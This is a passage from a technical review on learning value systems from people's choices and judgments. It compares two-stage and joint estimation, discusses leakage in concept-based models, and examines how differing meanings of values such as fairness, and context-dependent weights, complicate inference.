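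Vij and Hess found nearly identical coefficients, significance levels and fit whether they estimated the attitudes first or everything together. Their two-stage version used each employee's own ratings, but the Swiss one did not. This difference supports the explanation that the missing answers caused much of the Swiss gap. The eight choices also determined the groups almost regardless of how the attitudes entered the model, so a joint fit could change the valuations only slightly.

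Both procedures share a weakness. When each statement had its own coefficient, people who expected higher morale at home were more likely to belong to one of the groups that didn't value working there, while people who expected a better work-life balance were somewhat less likely to. Once the researchers combined these statements into one wellbeing score, both had to affect group membership in the same direction. Similarly, a comfort score built from waiting times and changes of train can't represent a traveller who hates changing trains but doesn't mind waiting.

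The older studies that Vij and Hess cite as also finding negligible differences are less reassuring than that. Raveau, Alvarez-Daziano and colleagues (2010), in *Sequential and Simultaneous Estimation of Hybrid Discrete Choice Models*, compared the two procedures on travel choices in Santiago and on synthetic data. Both gave unbiased coefficients, but problems arose when the researchers derived quantities such as the value of time, which is one coefficient divided by another, just like the ratio of two weights. Two coefficients can each be right on average and still give an unreliable ratio, especially when the denominator is small and uncertain.

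Bahamonde-Birke and Ortúzar (2014), in *Is sequential estimation a suitable second best for estimation of hybrid choice models?*, studied a bias that arises because the hidden attitude varies more than its predicted value. A correction works when this extra variation is small compared with the random part of the choice. When it is large, appropriate results aren't guaranteed.

A rough calculation shows why the size of the unpredicted part of a score matters. In a choice between two options, the Bradley-Terry formula is equivalent to adding random noise with a variance of 3.29 to the difference between their totals. If the unpredicted part adds a variance of 1 and the researcher ignores it, every coefficient shrinks by about 12%, and if it adds 9, by about 48%. Rescaling the weights to sum to one would undo this shrinkage only if the unpredicted part is unrelated to the other scores, which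 is probably not the case for related values such as speed and fuel saving.

### Intervals that are too narrow

The clearest difference between the procedures concerns uncertainty. A second stage that treats the first-stage results as known reports only part of the variance. Kuha and Bakk split the total into two terms:

total variance = variance if the measurement equations were known + variance from estimating them.

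In their simulations, the variance term that a careless researcher would report made up almost all of the total variance when the true coefficient was zero. When the coefficient was at its largest, this share fell below a third in some settings, and nominal 95% intervals covered the true value less than 70% of the time. For example, if the reported term is a quarter of the total variance, the real standard error is twice the reported one, and a nominal 95% interval covers the true value only about 67% of the time.

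For a value system, the interval may therefore be about right for a value that the agent ignores and far too narrow for the value that matters most. For example, if the unit of a score is uncertain by 10%, a weight of zero stays at zero, but a weight of 0.8 before rescaling is uncertain by 0.08, however many choices one observes.

Joint estimation includes both terms automatically, while two-stage estimation needs some extra work to include them. With 1,000 people, the two-stage intervals in Kuha and Bakk contained the true value close to 95% of the time when they included both terms. One way to estimate the missing term is to draw many plausible sets of first-stage coefficients and refit the second stage for each, much like resampling the grounding. *Estimating the variance-covariance matrix of two-step estimates of latent variable models* (2025) tests a partly simulation-based method for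 computing two-stage standard errors. In some of its simulations, joint estimation produced extreme coefficients, or the program failed to compute standard errors.

The correction doesn't always change the conclusions. When Vij and Hess redrew the parameters of their choice model and repeated the later steps, their results stayed qualitatively the same.

### Named concepts in image classifiers

A concept bottleneck model is an image classifier that predicts named concepts and then picks a label using only those predictions. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested the idea on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour, and on knee X-rays, with ten clinical concepts and a severity grade as the label. The concept predictor corresponds to the grounding, and the final step from concepts to label corresponds to the weights. They trained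 the models in three ways:

- *Independent training* fits the final step to the true concepts and the concept predictor separately.
- *Sequential training* fits the concept predictor first, holds it fixed, and fits the final step to its predictions.
- *Joint training* fits both parts at once by minimising the error on labels plus a fixed multiple of the error on concepts.

| Training | Bird species wrong | Bird concepts wrong | Error in X-ray grade |
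|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |

Joint training raised accuracy on the birds by about four percentage points and made no difference on the X-rays. It predicted the birds' concepts just as accurately, so at first sight the improvement had no drawback.

Accurately predicted concepts can still carry information beyond the concepts themselves. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with handwritten digits. The only concepts were whether a digit is a four and whether it is a five, and the task was to tell odd digits from even ones. For any other digit, the correct answer to both concepts is no, whether the digit is odd or even. Yet a classifier that used the predicted probabilities did better than chance. A seven might get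 a slightly different probability of being a four than an eight does, and the classifier can use that difference.

This kind of leakage doesn't require joint training. Even if the concept predictor is fully trained before the task of telling odd from even numbers is introduced, the final step will still use whatever information the predictor's outputs contain. Two-stage learning prevents the agent's choices from changing a value's score, but the score may already contain part of another value, as in the sustainability score that was 30% efficiency.

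Rounding each probability to yes or no prevents most of this leakage. This works for concepts such as "has a black wing", but not for a value system, which has to represent that one route is 0.8 points more sustainable and only 0.3 points less efficient. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) combines yes-or-no concepts with a side channel of unnamed ones, which can carry useful information missing from the named concepts. A side channel could also work for values. In the train study, an extra unnamed score might have picked up what the comfort score seems to have absorbed. However, nobody could say what the weight on the unnamed score means, and if that score were too flexible, it could determine most of the predictions.

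Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) propose two measures of leakage in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. One is how much more information the predicted concepts carry about the label than the true concepts do. The other is how much more the predicted concepts reveal about one another than the true ones do. They report that these measures predict how a model behaves when someone corrects its concepts by hand.

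Both ideas can be used to test a learned grounding, given a small set of trips with trusted scores. If the learned comfort score predicts a traveller's choices better than trusted comfort ratings do, it probably contains something besides comfort. If learned comfort and learned cost are more closely related than the trusted versions are, one probably includes part of the other. Noise can make a learned score a worse predictor, so a score can pass the first test and still contain leakage.

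### Robots and language-model rewards

Robot researchers have compared learning features first with learning a whole reward at once. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2021), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues teach a robot arm one missing feature at a time, such as closeness to a laptop. A person guides the arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. The program learns a score that falls along that path by comparing earlier positions with later ones in a Bradley-Terry-type formula, and these feature scores are the grounding. It then uses the person's corrections to the robot's movements to learn the weights, or how much each feature counts.

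They compared this with a deep version of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which learned the entire reward from demonstrations. The feature-first rewards were closer to the true ones and generalised better, with less human input. But the two methods received different kinds of input, and a guided path along which one feature goes from strong to weak is much more informative about that feature than a demonstration of a whole task. As with the Swiss attitudes, the comparison can't separate the effect of the order of learning from the effect of the data. It's good evidence for asking people about one feature at a time, but weaker evidence for freezing the features afterwards.

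In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) ask people which of several robot trajectories are similar and learn features from the answers. These features can make it easier to learn a person's preferences from a few comparisons, but they can't supply a value system because no one has labelled them as values such as safety or comfort.

Language-model developers use reward models to score answers, and some of these models score named attributes first. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used a two-stage design. They first fitted scores for 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and verbosity, to existing ratings. They then fixed those scores and trained a small network on overall preferences to choose the weights, which could differ from one prompt to another. Many of the scores rose with the length of the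 answer, so they subtracted a share of the verbosity score from each of the others until the correlation disappeared. This is a practical way to separate length from the other attributes before learning the weights, though it also removes any real connection between length and, say, thoroughness.

In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) jointly trained one shared network to give an overall score, learned from preferences, and attribute scores, learned from ratings. The preference data improved the attribute scores, and the attribute ratings made the overall score harder to exploit on unfamiliar inputs. This suggests that choices contain useful information about a grounding. However, the overall score came from a separate output rather than a weighted sum of the attribute scores, so the experiment can't show whether joint training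 recovers the right weights.

### What carries over to value systems

The result about narrow intervals should apply to values almost unchanged, because it depends only on treating an estimate as exact. The evidence on leakage should apply too, and the risk is probably greater for values, because a yes-or-no comparison doesn't fix the distances between scores and the joint fit can adjust them. A bird photograph, by contrast, has a correct answer for each concept.

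The stable values of time in the Swiss survey are a less reliable guide. A liking for cars is only weakly related to how long a particular trip takes, so changing the attitude's weight did not change the time coefficients. But comfort, speed and cost are often correlated, so an error in one score usually changes the other weights too.

The gains from joint training on bird photographs depend on having correct labels. The classifier is built to name species, so naming more of them correctly in new photographs is an improvement. There are no correct labels for checking estimates of a driver's priorities. The classifier's final step also learns from thousands of photographs, whereas a traveller's personal weights may be estimated from nine choices.

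Neither two-stage nor joint estimation helps when something outside the model affects both people's judgments and their choices. For example, a driver who grew up beside the highway may judge it greener than it is and also take it out of habit. Two-stage estimation would start from the biased judgment, and in joint estimation the driver's choices would seem to confirm it.

Where both kinds of data exist, a researcher can fit the two-stage version first, then let the choices adjust the grounding, and compare the scores before and after on trips with trusted measurements. If the scores are at least as accurate as before, a change in the weights is worth taking seriously. If the comfort score has moved away from trusted comfort ratings while the predictions improved, the new weight no longer measures how much comfort matters.

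## When people mean different things by the same value

Checking a comfort score against trusted comfort ratings works only if people agree on what comfort means. One traveller may mean a quiet seat and another a journey without changes. If a learner uses a single comfort score for both, the score will be wrong for at least one of them, and the difference in meaning will usually look like a difference in how much comfort matters to each.

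### The same weights, opposite choices

Suppose a neighbourhood help scheme is choosing between two ways of assigning tasks. Two members, Anna and Ben, both give fairness and efficiency weights of 0.5 each. Anna takes fairness to mean that the volunteers share the work equally, while Ben takes it to mean that nobody asks for more help than they offer.

| Option | Equal workload | Balanced give and take | Efficiency | Anna's total | Ben's total |
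|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Anna picks X and Ben picks Y. If the learned fairness score measures equal workload, Ben seems to give up a full point of fairness for a tenth of a point of efficiency. With a weight of w on fairness, that choice makes sense only if

0.5(1 − w) ≥ w + 0.4(1 − w),

so w can be at most 1/11, or about 0.09. His true weight is 0.5.

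A compromise score doesn't solve the problem. If fairness is 60% equal workload and 40% give and take, X scores 0.6 and Y scores 0.4. Anna's choice then implies a weight on fairness of at least 1/3 and Ben's a weight of at most 1/3, so Anna still seems to care more about fairness than Ben does. A method that groups people by their weights could put everyone like Ben into a group that apparently cares only about efficiency.

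A different choice can expose the mistake. Suppose option P is fair in both senses but slow, with an efficiency of 0.2, and option Q is unfair in both senses, with an efficiency of 0.8. Ben picks P. Under the equal-workload score, this requires a fairness weight of at least 0.375, which contradicts the limit of 0.09. Someone who really didn't care about fairness would have picked Q. A researcher who suspects that people mean different things by the same value should include some choices on which the likely meanings agree.

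### Arguments for a shared grounding

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that people's groundings may differ, but assume that a society agrees closely enough for one grounding to serve everyone. In their work on sequential decisions, they call this shared grounding necessary "as a basis for interpretation and comparison" of value systems. That is a good reason to want a shared grounding, but not evidence that one exists. If Anna's and Ben's weights both come from a score that only Anna accepts, the weights have the same unit, but Ben's doesn't measure how much he cares about fairness.

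In the study of train travellers, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues support the claim that people agree on what values mean partly by appealing to socialization, the process by which a society passes on its values. But they also use cultural influence to explain why people in the same social group give values similar weights. If upbringing can make priorities differ between groups, it can presumably make meanings differ too. They concede that the assumption of a shared grounding may fail in multicultural societies.

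The paper gives medicine as its example of a field with near-consensus on what values mean, and cites the Barcelona hospital study for this, which so far is a plan without results. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues want to use the same questionnaire to compare meanings between departments, hospitals and even countries, so they evidently think the meanings may differ. Near-consensus in medicine is plausible, but this study doesn't yet provide evidence for it.

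### Value taxonomies

Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, take the opposite position, that "there is no universal value taxonomy for fairness". The two meanings of fairness in the example come from their work on uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday tasks. An early community of single mothers wanted to stop members from asking for help without ever offering any, so they understood fairness as balanced give and take. That didn't suit a later community supporting older people, who usually ask for help without volunteering, so it understood fairness as an even division of work among the volunteers.

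A value taxonomy is a diagram that starts with a general label such as fairness, branches into more specific ideas, and ends in properties that a computer can check. For uHelp, one property compares how often a member asks for help with how often they offer it. Another counts only the times when someone accepted the offer. A third measures how evenly the volunteers share the tasks. (As printed, the formulas for the first two properties are satisfied when a member asks for more help than they give, which is the reverse of the written description. People can agree on the wording of a value and still end up with opposite scores.)

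Each community can set its own importance for each entry in the taxonomy, for example from −1 to 1. In the paper's illustration, the community supporting older people gives 0.9 to even workload and 0 to the other two properties. The single mothers, after seeing this new idea of fairness, give 0.8 to the balance of requests and offers and 0.7 to even workload.

For Anna and Ben, this suggests giving equal workload and balanced give and take their own scores. Anna's weights on the two are then 0.5 and 0, Ben's are 0 and 0.5, and both give efficiency 0.5. One grounding fits both people, and each person's two fairness weights add up to 0.5. But the researcher has to know the possible meanings in advance and needs more data to tell them apart. Ben's choice of Y, for example, shows only that his weight on equal workload doesn't exceed his weight on give and take by more than a tenth of his efficiency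 weight.

The importances in a taxonomy also differ from weights. Osman and d'Inverno average the importances of the specific entries to get the importance of the general one, and in their example they drop entries with an importance of zero. Fairness overall therefore gets 0.5 for someone who gives 0.5 to both kinds of fairness, and also for someone who gives 0.5 to one kind and zero to the other. In a weighted sum, fairness would count twice as much for the first person.

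### How much meanings differ between countries

Psychologists use the term "value instantiation" for a concrete behaviour that people see as an example of a value. In *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (2018), Hanel, Maio and colleagues asked 630 people at universities in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which particular values mattered. The study covered 23 values, with about 35 people per value in each country.

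Few examples were common even within one country. At least half of the participants gave the same example in only seven cases in Brazil, seven in the United Kingdom and none in India, where the answers were hard to interpret. Large differences between countries were rarer still. In one case, 62% of Brazilian participants but 3% of Indian participants mentioned putting rubbish in a bin as an example of protecting the environment.

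In a second study, 677 students in Brazil and the United Kingdom saw examples of behaviour and chose which of six values each one promoted most. For 86 of 137 examples, students in both countries clearly chose the value from which the researchers had derived the example. Five examples produced differences of at least 50 percentage points, including these four:

| Behaviour | Brazilian students | British students |
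|---|---|---|
| Travelling | Pleasure (84%) | Freedom (75%) |
| Living your own life and not following the crowd | Self-discipline (84%) | Freedom (83%) |
| Keeping a good work-life balance | Success (73%) | A varied life (79%) |
| Customer service | Social justice (61%) | Helpfulness (83%) |

On the whole, this supports a shared grounding. People often recognised examples they would not have thought of themselves. For instance, British participants mentioned saving water less often than Brazilians did, but British students still matched it to protecting the environment. This is a reason to ask people to compare options rather than give examples.

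However, the task was easier than value grounding learning. Two people can agree that travelling promotes freedom and still disagree about which of two trips promotes it more. The participants were also mostly students. Answers varied more within countries than between them, so nationality is probably a poor way to group people by what they mean by a value.

People can also agree on what a value means but disagree about whether a behaviour serves it. Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues (2019), in *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation*, ran an online experiment with 1,724 participants. They described the same behaviour neutrally, as serving a value, or as working against it. In all three trials, people's beliefs about whether the behaviour served the value affected how strongly, and in which direction, the value was related to their attitudes and intentions.

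In one of their examples, a person cares about nature but believes that electric cars harm it, so she dislikes them. If a learned score treats electric cars as green, avoiding them looks like a lack of concern for nature. The more she cares, the more firmly she avoids the cars, but a method that forbids negative weights can't give nature a weight below zero. Information about emissions might change her mind about the cars but wouldn't change Ben's mind about fairness, so it's useful to find out which kind of disagreement is involved.

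### When survey answers are comparable

Surveys that ask people directly how important their values are face a similar problem. Researchers test for measurement invariance, which means that a questionnaire works the same way in every group. There are three levels:

- *Configural invariance*: the same questions go with the same values in every group.
- *Metric invariance*: a given difference in how much people care about a value also changes their answers by the same amount in every group.
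- *Scalar invariance*: in addition, people who care equally about a value give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to.

Comparing group averages requires scalar invariance. Without it, a country with more dangerous streets may score higher on security than another because its people agree more with a question about avoiding dangerous places, even if people in both countries care equally about security.

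*Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (2014) describes earlier work on the European Social Survey, which measures Schwartz's values with 21 questions. Researchers had to merge some neighbouring values and could distinguish only seven. They established metric but not scalar invariance for these, so comparisons of country averages may not be meaningful. A review, *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, reports better results for Schwartz's four broader, higher-order values, with partial scalar invariance for three but only metric invariance for openness to change.

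*Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, a larger study by Schwartz and Cieciuch, tested a revised questionnaire on 53,472 people in 32 language versions. The questionnaire gave reliable scores for 15 of the 19 values in nearly every group, and for another two in most. Scores are reliable in this sense when the questions about a value get consistent answers within a group, but that doesn't guarantee that two groups' averages are comparable.

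These tests concern the importance people say they give to values, but they help show which differences between groups matter when weights are inferred from choices. The weights change if the two groups' scores differ in unit or meaning, but not if they differ only by a constant.

### Detecting disagreement about meaning

Coherence is an average over agents, so a few people who mean something different by a value can go unnoticed. Suppose 80 members of the help scheme understand fairness as Anna does and 20 as Ben does. If the learned grounding reproduces 98% of the judgments in the larger group and 60% in the smaller one, overall coherence is 0.90. It would also be 0.90 if everyone meant the same thing and answered carelessly one time in ten.

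Calculating coherence for each person separates these two explanations. If each person made 20 judgments, those who think like Ben would disagree with the grounding on about eight of them. Someone with a 10% error rate would have only about a 1 in 2,400 chance of disagreeing on eight or more. Calculating coherence for known groups, such as communities or professions, is also useful, though it can miss differences within a group.

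The next step is to check which comparisons people disagree on and who is in the minority on each. Careless mistakes should occur mainly between options that are about equally fair, and different people should make them. If people mean different things by fairness, the same people will repeatedly be in the minority on comparisons where those meanings conflict. Suppose 20 out of 100 people are in the minority on each of two comparisons. Only about four people should be in the minority on both if the mistakes are independent, but nearly all 20 could be if the cause is a difference in meaning.

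The learned scores don't show such a conflict. If 80 people call X fairer and 20 call Y fairer, the Bradley-Terry model scores X higher by the natural logarithm of 80/20, or about 1.4. It would do the same if everyone found X somewhat fairer and sometimes made a mistake. With an even split, the model would rate the two options as equally fair, even though everyone thinks one is fairer than the other.

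Detecting disagreement therefore requires several people to judge the same pairs, including some where the possible meanings favor different options. When workload and give-and-take usually improve together, most randomly chosen pairs would not reveal a disagreement. A researcher can also ask people to explain their answers on the pairs they judged differently.

The experiments on societies could not measure how common this problem is. In the simulations, all agents shared one true grounding, and in the train study, the same rules produced everyone's value-specific comparisons. The travellers had also compared different trips, so even if they had judged the values themselves, their judgements could not have been checked for disagreement on the same pairs.

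### Separate groundings and shared anchors

If the disagreement is real, the researcher can learn a separate grounding for each group. She could assign each person to the group whose grounding best reproduces that person's value-specific judgments, and then refit the groundings. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave groundings that vary between agents to future work.

A learner shouldn't use overall choices to decide who belongs to which group. Ben's choice of Y implies a fairness weight of at most 0.09 under Anna's meaning, but under his own meaning Y is better on both values, so any weight fits. If a learner may change the meaning whenever a choice looks odd, it can mistake real differences in priorities for differences in meaning.

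Learning separate groundings also divides up the data. Twenty people who each make 20 judgments provide only 400 comparisons, and the Firefighters grounding still had many errors even with 1,500 comparisons per value. Simple formulas need less data than neural networks. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues say their search for a formula can use the answers of a single professional, a department or a whole hospital.

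When each group has its own grounding, a group's weights can describe what its members care about, but they can't be compared directly with another group's. If fairness has a weight of 0.5 in one group and 0.4 in another, the groups may have different priorities, or the weights may just be in different units.

Shared anchor comparisons can restore a common unit. An anchor is a pair of options that people in every group rank the same way on a value, with a gap between them that every group considers about the same size. For the help scheme, one option could be a month in which everyone gives and receives the same amount of help. The other could be a month in which one volunteer does all the work and gets no help in return, which is unfair in both senses.

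Suppose the gap between these two months is 2 points in the first group's fairness score and 1 point in the second group's, while efficiency has the same unit in both. The first group has a fairness weight of 0.4 and the second 0.5. Setting both gaps to 1 point halves the first group's scores and so doubles its fairness weight relative to its efficiency weight:

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.57.

The first group now has the higher fairness weight, 0.57 compared with 0.50. The comparison shows how much efficiency each group would give up to move from the unfair month to the fair one. The groups may still mean different things by fairness, and they may still disagree about X and Y.

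Two groups may agree on which month is fairer but disagree on how much fairer it is, so their agreement isn't enough to make their weights comparable. Graded judgments can help, but people may use the scale differently. A second anchor provides a partial check. If the second anchor's gap is half as large as the first's in one group and twice as large in the other, no single change of unit will make the groups' scores match, and the researcher shouldn't compare their weights.

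### Weights that depend on context

People's priorities can also change with the situation. Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt (2025), in *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems*, let each person's weights depend on the context c while everyone keeps the same grounding. The score of an option e for person j is then

W_j(c) · G(e),

where G(e) is the list of value scores and W_j(c) the list of weights. A traveller might give time a weight of 0.7 on business trips and 0.3 on holiday. The researcher can compare two people in the same context, or one person in two contexts, because the scores stay the same. But nobody has a single weight on time any more, so a claim that one person cares more about time than another has to name the context.

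Too many contexts would make the weights meaningless. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns different weights at 9:00 and 9:01. They suggest limiting the number of contexts with simple rules or by grouping similar situations. They do not test this design, and they list groundings that vary with context as a future challenge.

Letting only the weights vary can't account for a change in what someone means by a value. Suppose someone belongs to both uHelp communities and chooses Y among the single mothers and X among the volunteers for older people. If the fairness score measures equal workload, her fairness weight must be at most 0.09 in the first community and at least 0.09 in the second. She would seem to care more about fairness when she helps older people, when only her idea of fairness has changed. If the two kinds of fairness have separate scores, as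 in a taxonomy, her weight can move from give and take to equal workload while her total weight on fairness stays the same.

Testing for such changes requires observing each person in several contexts. The Swiss train survey recorded whether each trip was for business, shopping, commuting or leisure, but each traveller had the same purpose for all nine choices. The group that put time first contained many business travellers, and the data can't show whether these people always care more about time or only when they travel for work.
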